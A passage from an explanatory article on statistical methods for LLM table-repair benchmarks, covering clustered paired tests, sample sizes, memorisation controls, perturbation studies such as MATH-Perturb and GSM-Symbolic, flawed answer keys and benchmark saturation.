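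Now suppose the 50 pairs come from 25 tables with two questions each, and the results fall like this:

| Tables | Result of the two pairs | Sum of $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both break | 2 |
| 4 | One breaks, one is unchanged | 1 |
| 2 | One goes in reverse, one is unchanged | −1 |
| 14 | Both are unchanged | 0 |

The drop is still 24 points, but the standard error rises to 9.0. Anglin found that an accurate interval for grouped data also needs a correction when there are few groups. With 25 tables, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.06 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 5 to 43 points.

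Grouping the pairs by table also changes the significance test. The exact McNemar test, which treats the 50 pairs as independent, gives *p* = 0.004. To account for the grouping, an evaluator can toss a coin for each table to decide whether to reverse both of its results, then count how often the total is at least as extreme as the observed 12. For the 11 tables with a nonzero sum, this happens in 54 of the 2,048 possible outcomes, so *p* = 0.026. The drop is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than when the pairs are treated as independent.

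Bowyer and colleagues say that confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors also have poor coverage in small sets. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy came close to the target coverage. The simplest solution for a set of 50 pairs is to use a different table for each pair.

### How many pairs a drop requires

Before writing any items, the makers can work out how many they need. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a real drop of a given size would produce a significant result four times in five. Let $p_b$ be the share of pairs that corruption breaks, $p_c$ the share that go in reverse, and *δ* the difference between them. At the 5% level, the required number of pairs is approximately

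$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b + p_c} + 0.84\sqrt{p_b + p_c - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Pairs broken | Pairs in reverse | Drop in points | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 4% | 24 | 42 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 469 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 | 1,960 |

The exact test needs a few more pairs than this, mainly in the top rows. Miller's sample-size formula is slightly simpler and gives 463 pairs instead of 469. Halving the drop roughly triples or quadruples the number of pairs needed. Reversals make a drop of the same size harder to detect.

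Fifty pairs are therefore enough to detect a drop like GPT-5.2's, but they would detect a five-point drop at best about one time in seven. If a model fails the clean version but solves the corrupted one in 5% of pairs, 50 pairs have 80% power only for drops of about 22 points or more. Making the roughly 470 pairs needed for a five-point drop would take more than nine weeks at the pace of the two experts who made the 50-item set. The 506-item set exceeds the 469 pairs needed if items are independent, but with Miller's correlation of 0.28, the design effect raises that requirement to about 550.

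Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, comparing two models that differ by three points takes 969 questions under his assumptions. Experts who make a small set choose faults that they expect to do serious damage, so the set can establish that a model has a large weakness. They shouldn't also use it to rank models that are a few points apart.

### More attempts or more questions

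Running the same 50 questions again is much cheaper than writing new ones, but it reduces only one of two sources of error. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, and another set of questions might be easier or harder. Miller separates the two. If $x_i$ is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its results on that question, and *K* the number of attempts per question, the variance of the average score is

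$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

More attempts reduce only the second term, whereas more questions reduce both. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, which makes Var(*x*) equal to 1/12 and the average $\sigma_i^2$ equal to 1/6. The standard errors are then:

| Questions | Attempts per question | Answers | Standard error in points |
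|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 5.3 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 4.1 |

Asking 150 questions once is as precise as asking 50 questions any number of times. Three attempts at each of 50 questions are still worthwhile if experts have no time to write more questions, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar benefit from testing each question in a second table format. But treating the 150 answers as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Averaging the attempts for each question, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages, avoids this problem.

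*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, shows how large this mistake can be. Its repeated trials share prompts and game histories. Resampling whole groups of trials, instead of treating every trial as independent, made the intervals 4.1 times as wide in the median case.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for an agent's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task. If a model repairs one shifted table in three out of three attempts, the interval is 44% to 100%, and it applies only to the model's success rate on that table.

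Lowering the temperature reduces random variation without requiring more attempts, and Dutta and colleagues set it to 0.1. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. In his example, a model at temperature 0 always gives the answer it would otherwise give more than half the time, so each question becomes either always right or always wrong. Var(*x*) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single attempt at the normal temperature. The score is therefore no more precise than it was with one attempt, and further attempts can't make it more precise.

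Adding questions or attempts does not correct a biased scorer. If a language model judge scores answers from corrupted tables more harshly, a larger set only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate of the drop in score. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a sample of answers that people have also scored, then corrects the results. With 50 pairs and one attempt at each version, each model produces only 100 answers, so the experts can score them all themselves.

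## When the model may have memorised the clean version

Adding more pairs doesn't help if the model has memorised the answers. Pasupat and Liang published the tables, questions and answers of WikiTableQuestions in 2015. A model trained on one of these items might answer it from memory without using the table. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data *contamination*.

People usually cite contamination to explain a large drop in score, on the grounds that the model recalls the answer to a familiar item and fails when an edit makes the item unfamiliar. But memory can also make the drop smaller. Both versions of each pair in the 506-item set have the same answer, so a model that remembers it can get both right without repairing the corrupted version.

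Let *m* be the share of questions whose answers the model recalls when the table is clean, and *h* the share of those it still recalls when the table is corrupted. If it would otherwise score $s_c$ and $s_d$ by reading the tables, its measured accuracies are

$$C = m + (1 - m)s_c \qquad D = mh + (1 - mh)s_d$$

Suppose a model would score 80% on clean tables and 60% on corrupted ones by reading alone, and that it has memorised 30% of the answers.

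| Memorised answers that survive the corruption | Clean | Corrupted | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 60% | 26 points |
| Half | 86% | 66% | 20 points |
| All | 86% | 72% | 14 points |

### New numbers, same method

An edit that changes the right answer makes a memorised answer wrong. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made such edits in *MATH-Perturb* to the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of American competition problems. Twelve PhD students rewrote each problem in two ways. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, leaves the original method working. The hard edit is also small but makes that method fail. A second annotator checked every answer, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every case where o1-mini's answer differed from the key. They kept 279 problems, each with both edits. The scores below are percentages for four of the 18 models tested, all from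 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits are the control for memorised answers. o1-mini scored no lower on them than on the originals, so memorised answers can't explain much of its success on the originals. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, lost about two-thirds of its score. Its entire loss was on problems from MATH's training set, where its correct answers fell from 53 to 12 out of 164. On problems from the test set, they rose from 6 to 9 out of 115.

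The other models show a less regular pattern. GPT-4o lost 7.9 points on problems from the training part and 0.9 on the rest, which also suggests some memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.5 and 7.0 points respectively. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the test part is public too.

### Harder problems

The hard edits reduced every model's score, but the annotators had designed them to require harder mathematics. (o1-mini's score fell 15.8 points from the originals. The 16.49 points in the abstract is its drop from the simple edits.) One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations one after another, and the first and third presenters must each have sat next to the second. The answer is 1/36, because only a third of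 the possible orders put the middle person second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

To see how common such errors were, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. With so few solutions, the 95% interval for o1-mini is 22% to 61%. They had to read the solutions because models rarely repeated the original problem's answer. For 15 of the 18 models, less than a tenth of the errors were repeats of that answer.

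Changing a problem can also make it harder unintentionally. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 was more than one standard deviation above the average on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation and concluded that the models imitated solutions from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

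*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article, weakens that conclusion by pointing out that a score on 100 questions has a wide confidence interval and that the published template draws larger numbers than the original problem. The original has 62 toys, but the template allows only 100 to 500. Using a separate test of addition, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. But the same calculation for Llama 3 8B gives a difference of only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

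Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that its numbers are systematically larger than those in the originals. They reran 20 open-weight models and analysed the results with a method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight models' performance changed significantly, and four of those changes were no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. When they had the eight models write a Python function and ran it, so that the models didn't have to do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer predicted errors. phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the prompt's worked examples but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that arithmetic caused the drop. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

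The other 12 models haven't been shown to be robust, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points would often not be statistically significant. The 21 high scores in Mirzadeh and colleagues' results aren't independent evidence either, since every model answered the same 100 questions, and those questions used smaller numbers than the altered versions.

Editing medical questions can change the task in another way. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

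| Model | Right, original | Right, edited | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These drops come from the paper's table, but three of them appear with different models in its text. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from another version of the data, because their limits correspond to whole-number counts out of 74, not 68.

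Bedi and colleagues attribute the drops to pattern matching, but memorised answers are an unlikely cause. If the new option kept the old one's letter, a model that had memorised only the letter would still be right. A model that had memorised the text "Reassurance" could choose "None of the other answers" because that text was missing. The edited question is probably harder, though, because the model has to judge that the best remaining option isn't good enough, instead of just picking the best one. Clinicians could answer both versions to show how much harder it is. A second control would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keep the right one. If accuracy fell there too, the unusual option itself would be causing errors.

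### Edits that look like mistakes

A model may sometimes read an edit as a mistake by the person asking. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, had 17 annotators collect simple Chinese puzzles and change a condition in each so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one original puzzle, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the solver has to work out when they meet. In the edited version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. At least one of six moderators reviewed each pair, which left 158 text pairs and 57 image pairs.

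Scores on the edited text puzzles were on average 52 points lower than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7% and o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. The clean scores were high partly because the originals were selected from puzzles that leading models could already solve. Thirty-two of the edited text puzzles have no solution, and no model recognised more than 15% of these as unsolvable.

A model that reads "in opposite directions" as a typing error and answers the usual question gets no credit here, although the Microsoft benchmark rewards roughly this kind of repair. To test whether such repairs explain the drop in scores, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. They report that the average drop was still 46.9 points, but this seems to compare edited puzzles with the instruction to originals without it. With the instruction on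 both versions, the published scores give a drop of about 44 points, so the typing-error explanation accounts for perhaps eight points of the drop seen without the instruction. The instruction also lowered some scores on the originals, as some models became too strict and began to question the wording of ordinary puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

The image pairs give more direct evidence of recall. Many of the originals are famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the originals and 17.9% on the edited versions. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely than others to name the illusion. These models apparently recognised the illusion and then missed the change.

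Ambiguity can cause a large drop in accuracy as well. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, in one case by more than 65%.

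*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun posted on LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original study's irrelevant remarks were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that failed was a note that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a sensible reader might well use in the calculation. On the 117 problems whose remarks passed, accuracy fell by zero to two points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

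That is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but the filter is a language model. Remarks that one model labels clearly irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore, in which case the filter would discard fair but difficult items. A second audit by Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the drop still vanished. People haven't judged the remarks, though a panel of readers could go through all 945 in a few days.

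The four explanations of a drop therefore need different controls:

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Change the answer but keep the method and difficulty |
| Harder problem | Test people on both versions, match the size of the numbers, and allow code for the arithmetic |
| Odd or ambiguous wording | Ask people whether the edit has one reading, and add the same instruction about literal wording to both versions |
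| Failure of reasoning | On items that pass the other checks, read the solutions for conditions that the edit removed |

### Have models memorised the tables?

Few researchers have checked for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviews work on language models built for tables and finds only one paper that explicitly examines it.

The obvious way to test for memorisation is to hide part of a table and ask the model to fill it in. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) introduced four tests for memorised tables, but found cases in which a model had seen the data in training and could work with it, yet showed no sign of memorisation. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) confirms that such tests can miss contamination. On iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 rows correctly,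 while a Llama model with 8 billion completed five. All models reconstructed almost nothing from two other popular datasets, adult and titanic, although a more sensitive method found contamination there.

A correct guess doesn't prove memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and asked six models to reconstruct them. DeepSeek-R1 partly succeeded in 76.6% of cases, but it never recovered the exact word when asked to fill in a hidden word of the question. A model that knows the subject may simply guess a plausible option. By this test, science and mathematics were the most contaminated subjects, but when the questions were reworded, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 20 points each.

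These datasets test prediction or general knowledge, so they reveal little about WikiTableQuestions. In the Microsoft results, GPT-5.4 solved 22 of 61 vertical shifts with text, a sandbox and a warning. It would have solved every shift whose answer it could recall whatever the state of the table, so 22 is a rough upper limit on the number of such answers. It might still have memorised other answers that it recalls only when the table looks familiar, and those would inflate the drop between clean and corrupted tables.

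The 50-item set offers a partial check on memorisation, because experts wrote its questions. GPT-5.2 still lost 22 points on it, so a large drop can occur without memorised pairs of questions and answers. However, some of the tables are public, and a model may have learned facts in them from other sources. For example, it may have learned from text about the Olympics that more than 20 nations took part in the 1900 Games in Paris.

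Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expected their 35 versions of each table to limit the benefit of memorisation, since a model that recalled an answer in only one version would get 2.8% of the credit. This works if recall depends on the exact form of the input. A model that has linked the question to its answer could recall the answer in all 35 versions.

### Three controls for a table benchmark

The easiest control is to ask each question without its table. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) did this with 500 multiple-choice questions about tables from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell nearly to random guessing, so those models needed the tables. Newer models may know more, so the test has to be repeated for each one.

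With 50 pairs, this adds 50 questions per model. The evaluator can then recalculate the drop without the questions that the model answered correctly from memory. Suppose the earlier model, which solves 45 clean questions and 33 corrupted ones, answers eight without the table. If it also solved those eight in both versions, removing them leaves 37 clean and 25 corrupted questions correct out of 42, and the drop rises from 24 points to 28.6. If it solved all eight in clean form but only two in corrupted form, removing them leaves 37 and 31, and the drop falls to 14.3. The first result suggests that memory was hiding fragility, and the second suggests that the corruption added to the drop by preventing recall. Some of the eight may be lucky guesses, so it is better to ask each question several times. The test will also miss a model that recalls an answer only when it sees the table.

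Altering the values also catches a model that answers from memory, because the memorised answer becomes wrong. The same new values must go into both the clean and the corrupted table. Someone also has to check that recalling the original answer, reading the corrupted table as it stands, and repairing the table first give three different answers. In the Olympic example, the question is which city first hosted at least 20 nations, and the corruption shifts the Nations column down by one row.

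| Nations in 1896, 1900 and 1904 | Right answer | Answer from memory | Careless answer after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 24, 12 (original) | Paris | Paris | St. Louis |
| 24, 14, 12 | Athens | Paris | Paris |
| 14, 12, 24 | St. Louis | Paris | None |

With the original values, a model could answer Paris by repairing the problem or from memory. With the second set, it could answer Paris from memory or through carelessness. Only the third set distinguishes repair, memory and carelessness, though it leaves 24 in a row without a city, which makes the slip easier to notice. A longer table would give more choice.

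If the prompt tells the model to correct inconsistencies, the model may change an altered value, such as a false Olympic figure, back to the true one. Invented cities and events avoid this problem because the model has no true values to restore.

New private tables with new questions protect against both memorised answers and background knowledge, as long as their contents aren't public in another form. They are also the most expensive option, because experts have to write every pair from scratch. Comparing the drop on private tables with the drop on public ones is also imprecise. If each drop has a standard error of 7.2 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between them has a standard error of about 10, so only a gap of 20 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Altered values allow a closer comparison because the layout and the question stay the same.

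Private tables lose their protection once the makers publish them. The makers could release a few examples with a full specification of the distortions and keep the rest for later models, but then outsiders can't check the answer keys. For a set of 50, a reasonable compromise is to publish all the pairs and a script that puts new values into the tables and recalculates the answers. Each altered table still has to go through the careless-answer check.

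## What a small curated set can stand for

The two experts who wrote the 50-item set could not know whether 50 other items would have given similar results. The 506-item set allows a partial check, because Dutta and colleagues tested three models on both sets. The models always received the tables as text, and the two table-trained models could also run code. The first four columns of figures are percentages and the last two are points.

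| Model | Clean, 50 | Clean, 506 | Distorted, 50 | Distorted, 506 | Drop, 50 | Drop, 506 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74 | 74.70 | 60 | 55.25 | 14 | 19.45 |
| TableGPT2-7B | 48 | 46.96 | 12 | 10.84 | 36 | 36.12 |
| TableLLM-7B | 32 | 34.79 | 10 | 7.76 | 22 | 27.03 |

The six accuracies differ by 2.1 points on average and by 4.75 at most. At these accuracies, a score on 50 items has a standard error of four to seven points, so even two random samples from the same pool would usually agree less closely, and luck probably contributed to the match.

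The differences between kinds of distortion also appeared in the large set. DeepSeek solved 54% of the structural items in the small set (15 of 28) and 51% in the large one. It solved 68% of the semantic items in the small set (15 of 22) and 60% in the large one. All three models did worse on structural distortions than on semantic ones in both sets. Vertical shifts also remained hard, so a pattern first seen in 11 items held on new tables and with new models.

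The effect of the warning prompt did not carry over from the small set to the large one. With the warning, DeepSeek solved three fewer distorted items in the small set, a loss of 6 points, but gained 0.7 points in the large set. TableLLM showed the opposite pattern, gaining one item in the small set and losing half a point in the large one. In January, Dutta and colleagues suggested that the warning had conflicted with DeepSeek's trained habits. But the loss may have been due to chance. Even in the strongest case for a real effect, where only three answers changed and all got worse, the McNemar test gives *p* = 0.25.

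### What else changed

The comparison isn't a clean replication. The scores on the 50-item set are pass@3, while the later paper doesn't mention pass@3 and reports the variance across five runs. If the later scores are for single attempts, that alone should make them lower, so their closeness to the earlier scores could mean that another difference offset this effect. The two sets also aren't fully independent. Experts made the first by hand and a program corrupted the tables for the second, but both use tables from WikiTableQuestions.

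Different frontier models were tested on the two sets. With text and a sandbox, GPT-5.2 solved every clean question in the small set, but the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 84% in the large one. Harder questions, stricter scoring and wrong answer keys could all contribute to this gap. The drops in accuracy on corrupted questions are closer, at 22 points for GPT-5.2 and 19 for GPT-5.4, although Opus 4.6 lost only 8.7.

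The mix of distortions changed too. Vertical shifts make up 22% of the small set and 12% of the large one. If they had made up 22% of the large set, GPT-5.4's score with text, a sandbox and a warning would have been about 70% instead of 74%.

### Who chose the faults

A few people decided which distortions went into each set, and nobody has shown that real tables contain them in the same proportions. Most benchmarks have a similar weakness. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. They found that 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. (The reviewers' agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that they coded twice, so these percentages are approximate.)

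Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and argue that a small, well-designed set can then support stronger conclusions than a larger one. The makers of a table benchmark could collect damaged tables from actual use, count each type of fault, write enough items to measure performance on each type, and weight the results by the counts. The weights can change the overall score a great deal. Suppose 60% of the faulty tables in one office have stray characters, 30% have footnote markers and 10% have vertical shifts. Based on its scores for each type, Opus 4.6 would get 87% there when given text, a sandbox and a warning. In an office with 60% vertical shifts, 30% merged content and 10% stray characters, it would get 66%.

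### Small tables and simple questions

The tables in the 50-item set average 19 rows, but many spreadsheets have thousands. How much this matters depends on whether the model can run code. *RADAR* tested four models on versions of the same ten tasks, with tables from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Without code, accuracy fell steadily as the tables grew, to nearly zero at the largest size. The models tended to work through a table row by row, and did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow ones with the same number of tokens. With code, accuracy stayed roughly level. On clean tables of about 8,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 solved 17.0% of tasks without code and 98.1% with it.

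Results from small tables are therefore a poor guide to how a model that can't run code would handle a long spreadsheet. They may be a better guide for a model that can, but the prompts in *RADAR* also contained the whole table as text. A model that is given only a file, and prints only its first few rows, could miss that the values in row 300 have shifted into the wrong columns.

Simple questions make failures in a paired test easier to interpret. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to control for skills they don't mean to measure, such as following a complicated output format. GPT-5.2 answered all 50 clean questions, so difficulty with counting or sorting is an unlikely reason for its 11 failures on the distorted tables. However, the result is weak evidence about longer analyses, in which one unnoticed fault may affect several later steps.

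### Items written to defeat a model

*RADAR* encouraged its 12 experts to design inconsistencies and analytical failures that frontier models struggle with. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it makes the scores hard to interpret as averages.

Selecting items because a model fails them can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail 30% of a large pool of candidate items, and each fails half of the items that the other fails. If the makers keep only the items that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally good on the full pool. Some of the first model's failures will have been due to chance, so it would probably score above 0% on a second run.

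There is no sign that *RADAR* selected its items this strictly. Its experts drew on their own experience, and a separate team then wrote the code that corrupts the tables. Still, its low scores are better evidence of which faults models mishandle than of how often models mishandle ordinary data. Benchmark makers who test drafts on a model should name the model, report how many candidates they tried and discarded, and leave that model out of the ranking. Or they can choose the distortions and the selection rule before they run any model.

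### A filter from the same family

Claude Opus 4.5 filtered the 3,891 candidates for the 506-item set before they reached the human annotators. Its successor, Opus 4.6, then scored highest. If the two models share blind spots, Opus 4.5 may have removed pairs that Opus 4.6 would have failed.

With text and a sandbox, Opus 4.6 solved 18 more clean questions than GPT-5.4 and 70 more distorted ones. Its lead was also larger on distorted tables than on clean ones in three of the other four conditions. Either a biased filter or a greater ability to repair tables could produce this pattern. The 50-item set had no such filter, but the only frontier models tested on it were from OpenAI, so it can't be used to compare Opus with GPT.

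The filter may have widened Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4, but it probably didn't create it. The filter can't have caused GPT-5.4's errors on the pairs that remain, so it could have favored Opus 4.6 only by removing pairs that GPT-5.4 would have handled relatively well. Opus 4.6 solved 70 more of the 506 pairs that passed. If 5% of the filter's rejections were mistaken, it removed 160 good pairs, and GPT-5.4 would need to solve 70 more of those than Opus 4.6 to cancel the lead. That seems unlikely given its results on the pairs that passed.

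To test this directly, people could pick out the sound pairs from the rejected candidates and run both models on them. The makers of a new set could use two filter models from different developers and send the human annotators every pair that either filter accepts.

### Wrong answers in the key

The answers in the 506-item set come from WikiTableQuestions. There seems to be no published audit of how many are wrong, but audits of related collections have found many errors.

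*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) re-examined samples from 15 popular benchmarks. One was TabFact, in which models judge whether statements about a table are true. The revision removed 27 of 200 TabFact items as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to three more. This eliminated about three-quarters of the errors that models had made on the original sample. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, at their highest reasoning settings, made no errors on the remaining 173 items.

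Vendrow and colleagues call such cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. To find the flaws, they gave each question to several frontier models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. This takes little work for a small set, but it misses any flawed question where every model's answer matches the key. In the 50-item set, for example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both matched the key on the ambiguous question about population growth when given the clean table.

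Error rates are even higher in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a model must turn a plain-language question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses a column that includes kindergarten. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in only 32.3%, so the rate depends on how hard auditors look and what they count as errors. Jin and colleagues include ambiguous questions. Some questions can't be answered from the database. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes one that asks how many products were discontinued, which the database doesn't record.

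Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems on it. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated strongly with the ranking on the full set of 1,534 questions (0.85), but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected sample (0.32, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 for 16 systems). A small sample can therefore predict the results of a large set accurately and still give the wrong ranking, because both contain the same kinds of error. This is also a reason for caution about the agreement between the two Microsoft sets, although the experts wrote new questions and answers for the first one.

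Wrong keys affect an accuracy drop less than they affect a ranking. Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model never gives those wrong answers. Then

$$\text{measured drop} = (1 - e) \times \text{true drop}$$

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model whose true accuracy falls from 95% to 75% appears to fall from 85.5% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points instead of 20. The robustness ratio stays the same because both accuracies shrink by the same factor. Opus 4.6's best clean score on the 506-item set is 88.3%, so wrong keys and scoring mismatches can affect at most about 12% of the items, unless the model sometimes agreed with a wrong key. An auditor could start with the clean questions that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed.

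### Whether the score measures repair

Even when its answer key is correct, a benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability. Ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, gave results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

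Scores on distorted tables could similarly reflect general skill with tables. Six models took the 506-item test with the tables as text, and all but DeepSeek also took it with code. The models rank in the same order on distorted tables as on clean ones, so the clean half alone would have been enough to rank these six.

Other results suggest that the distorted half measures something the clean half doesn't. Given text, Opus 4.6 scored about the same on clean tables without a sandbox (87.98%) as with one (87.55%), but on distorted tables it scored 72.46% without a sandbox and 78.85% with one. The evidence would be stronger if another benchmark of damaged tables ranked the same models in a similar order by how much their scores dropped. This can't be checked with the published results, because the Microsoft benchmark, *RADAR* and *TrustDABench* have no models in common.

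Bean and colleagues also advise benchmark makers to measure the parts of an ability separately, which for damaged tables are finding the fault and repairing it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) provides human-reviewed annotations for 154 of the damaged tables in *RADAR*. For each affected row, the annotations list the columns involved, the visible evidence of the fault, and whether to edit the row or drop it. An evaluator can then check whether a model found the right rows even when its final answer is wrong. Thirteen of the 154 tables have no affected rows, so evaluators can't use the annotations to measure detection there. Experts who damaged 50 compact tables themselves would need little time to annotate them this way, since they already know where the faults are.

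Comparisons with human performance and with a realistic setting would also help show what the score means. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in 32.4% of the benchmarks and a comparison with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### How a set ages

Vendrow and colleagues describe the typical life cycle of a benchmark. Models score below 50% when it is published, and once scores reach 90% or 95%, people call it *saturated*, blame the remaining errors on bad items, and move on to something harder. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned existing benchmarks, they found that some of the remaining errors were real model mistakes. All 24 models they tested, in settings current in early 2025, made at least one mistake on 274 cleaned GSM8K problems.

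The strongest models saturated the clean half of the 50-item set from the start, which is not a problem because that half serves as the control. The distorted half was not yet saturated when Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.2. Their scores on the 506-item set date from May 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do. If the overall score saturates, the vertical shifts will probably remain informative the longest, and evaluators could report them separately or write more.

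A perfect score on 50 distorted tables wouldn't show that a model is reliable. A model that fails 5% of such tables still has an 8% chance of solving all 50. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, it would have to solve about 300 independent items without error.

Publishing a set also makes it less useful over time. Dutta and colleagues have released all 506 items, so a developer may train on them by accident or on purpose. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and checking for contamination from the start. They also note that a widely used benchmark can lose value even if nobody trains on its items, because researchers keep the methods that happen to do well on it.

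Keeping items private offers only limited protection against training on distortions, because anyone who knows the nine types can write a program that makes thousands of examples. Dutta and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on distorted tables by 4.8 points with only a small amount of such training, and Gemma's score rose too. They didn't test the models on a type of distortion they hadn't been trained on, so it isn't clear whether the models learned to inspect tables in general or to recognise the faults they had seen. Keeping one or two types of distortion secret, as well as some items, would let later evaluators tell which.

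### Four claims of increasing difficulty

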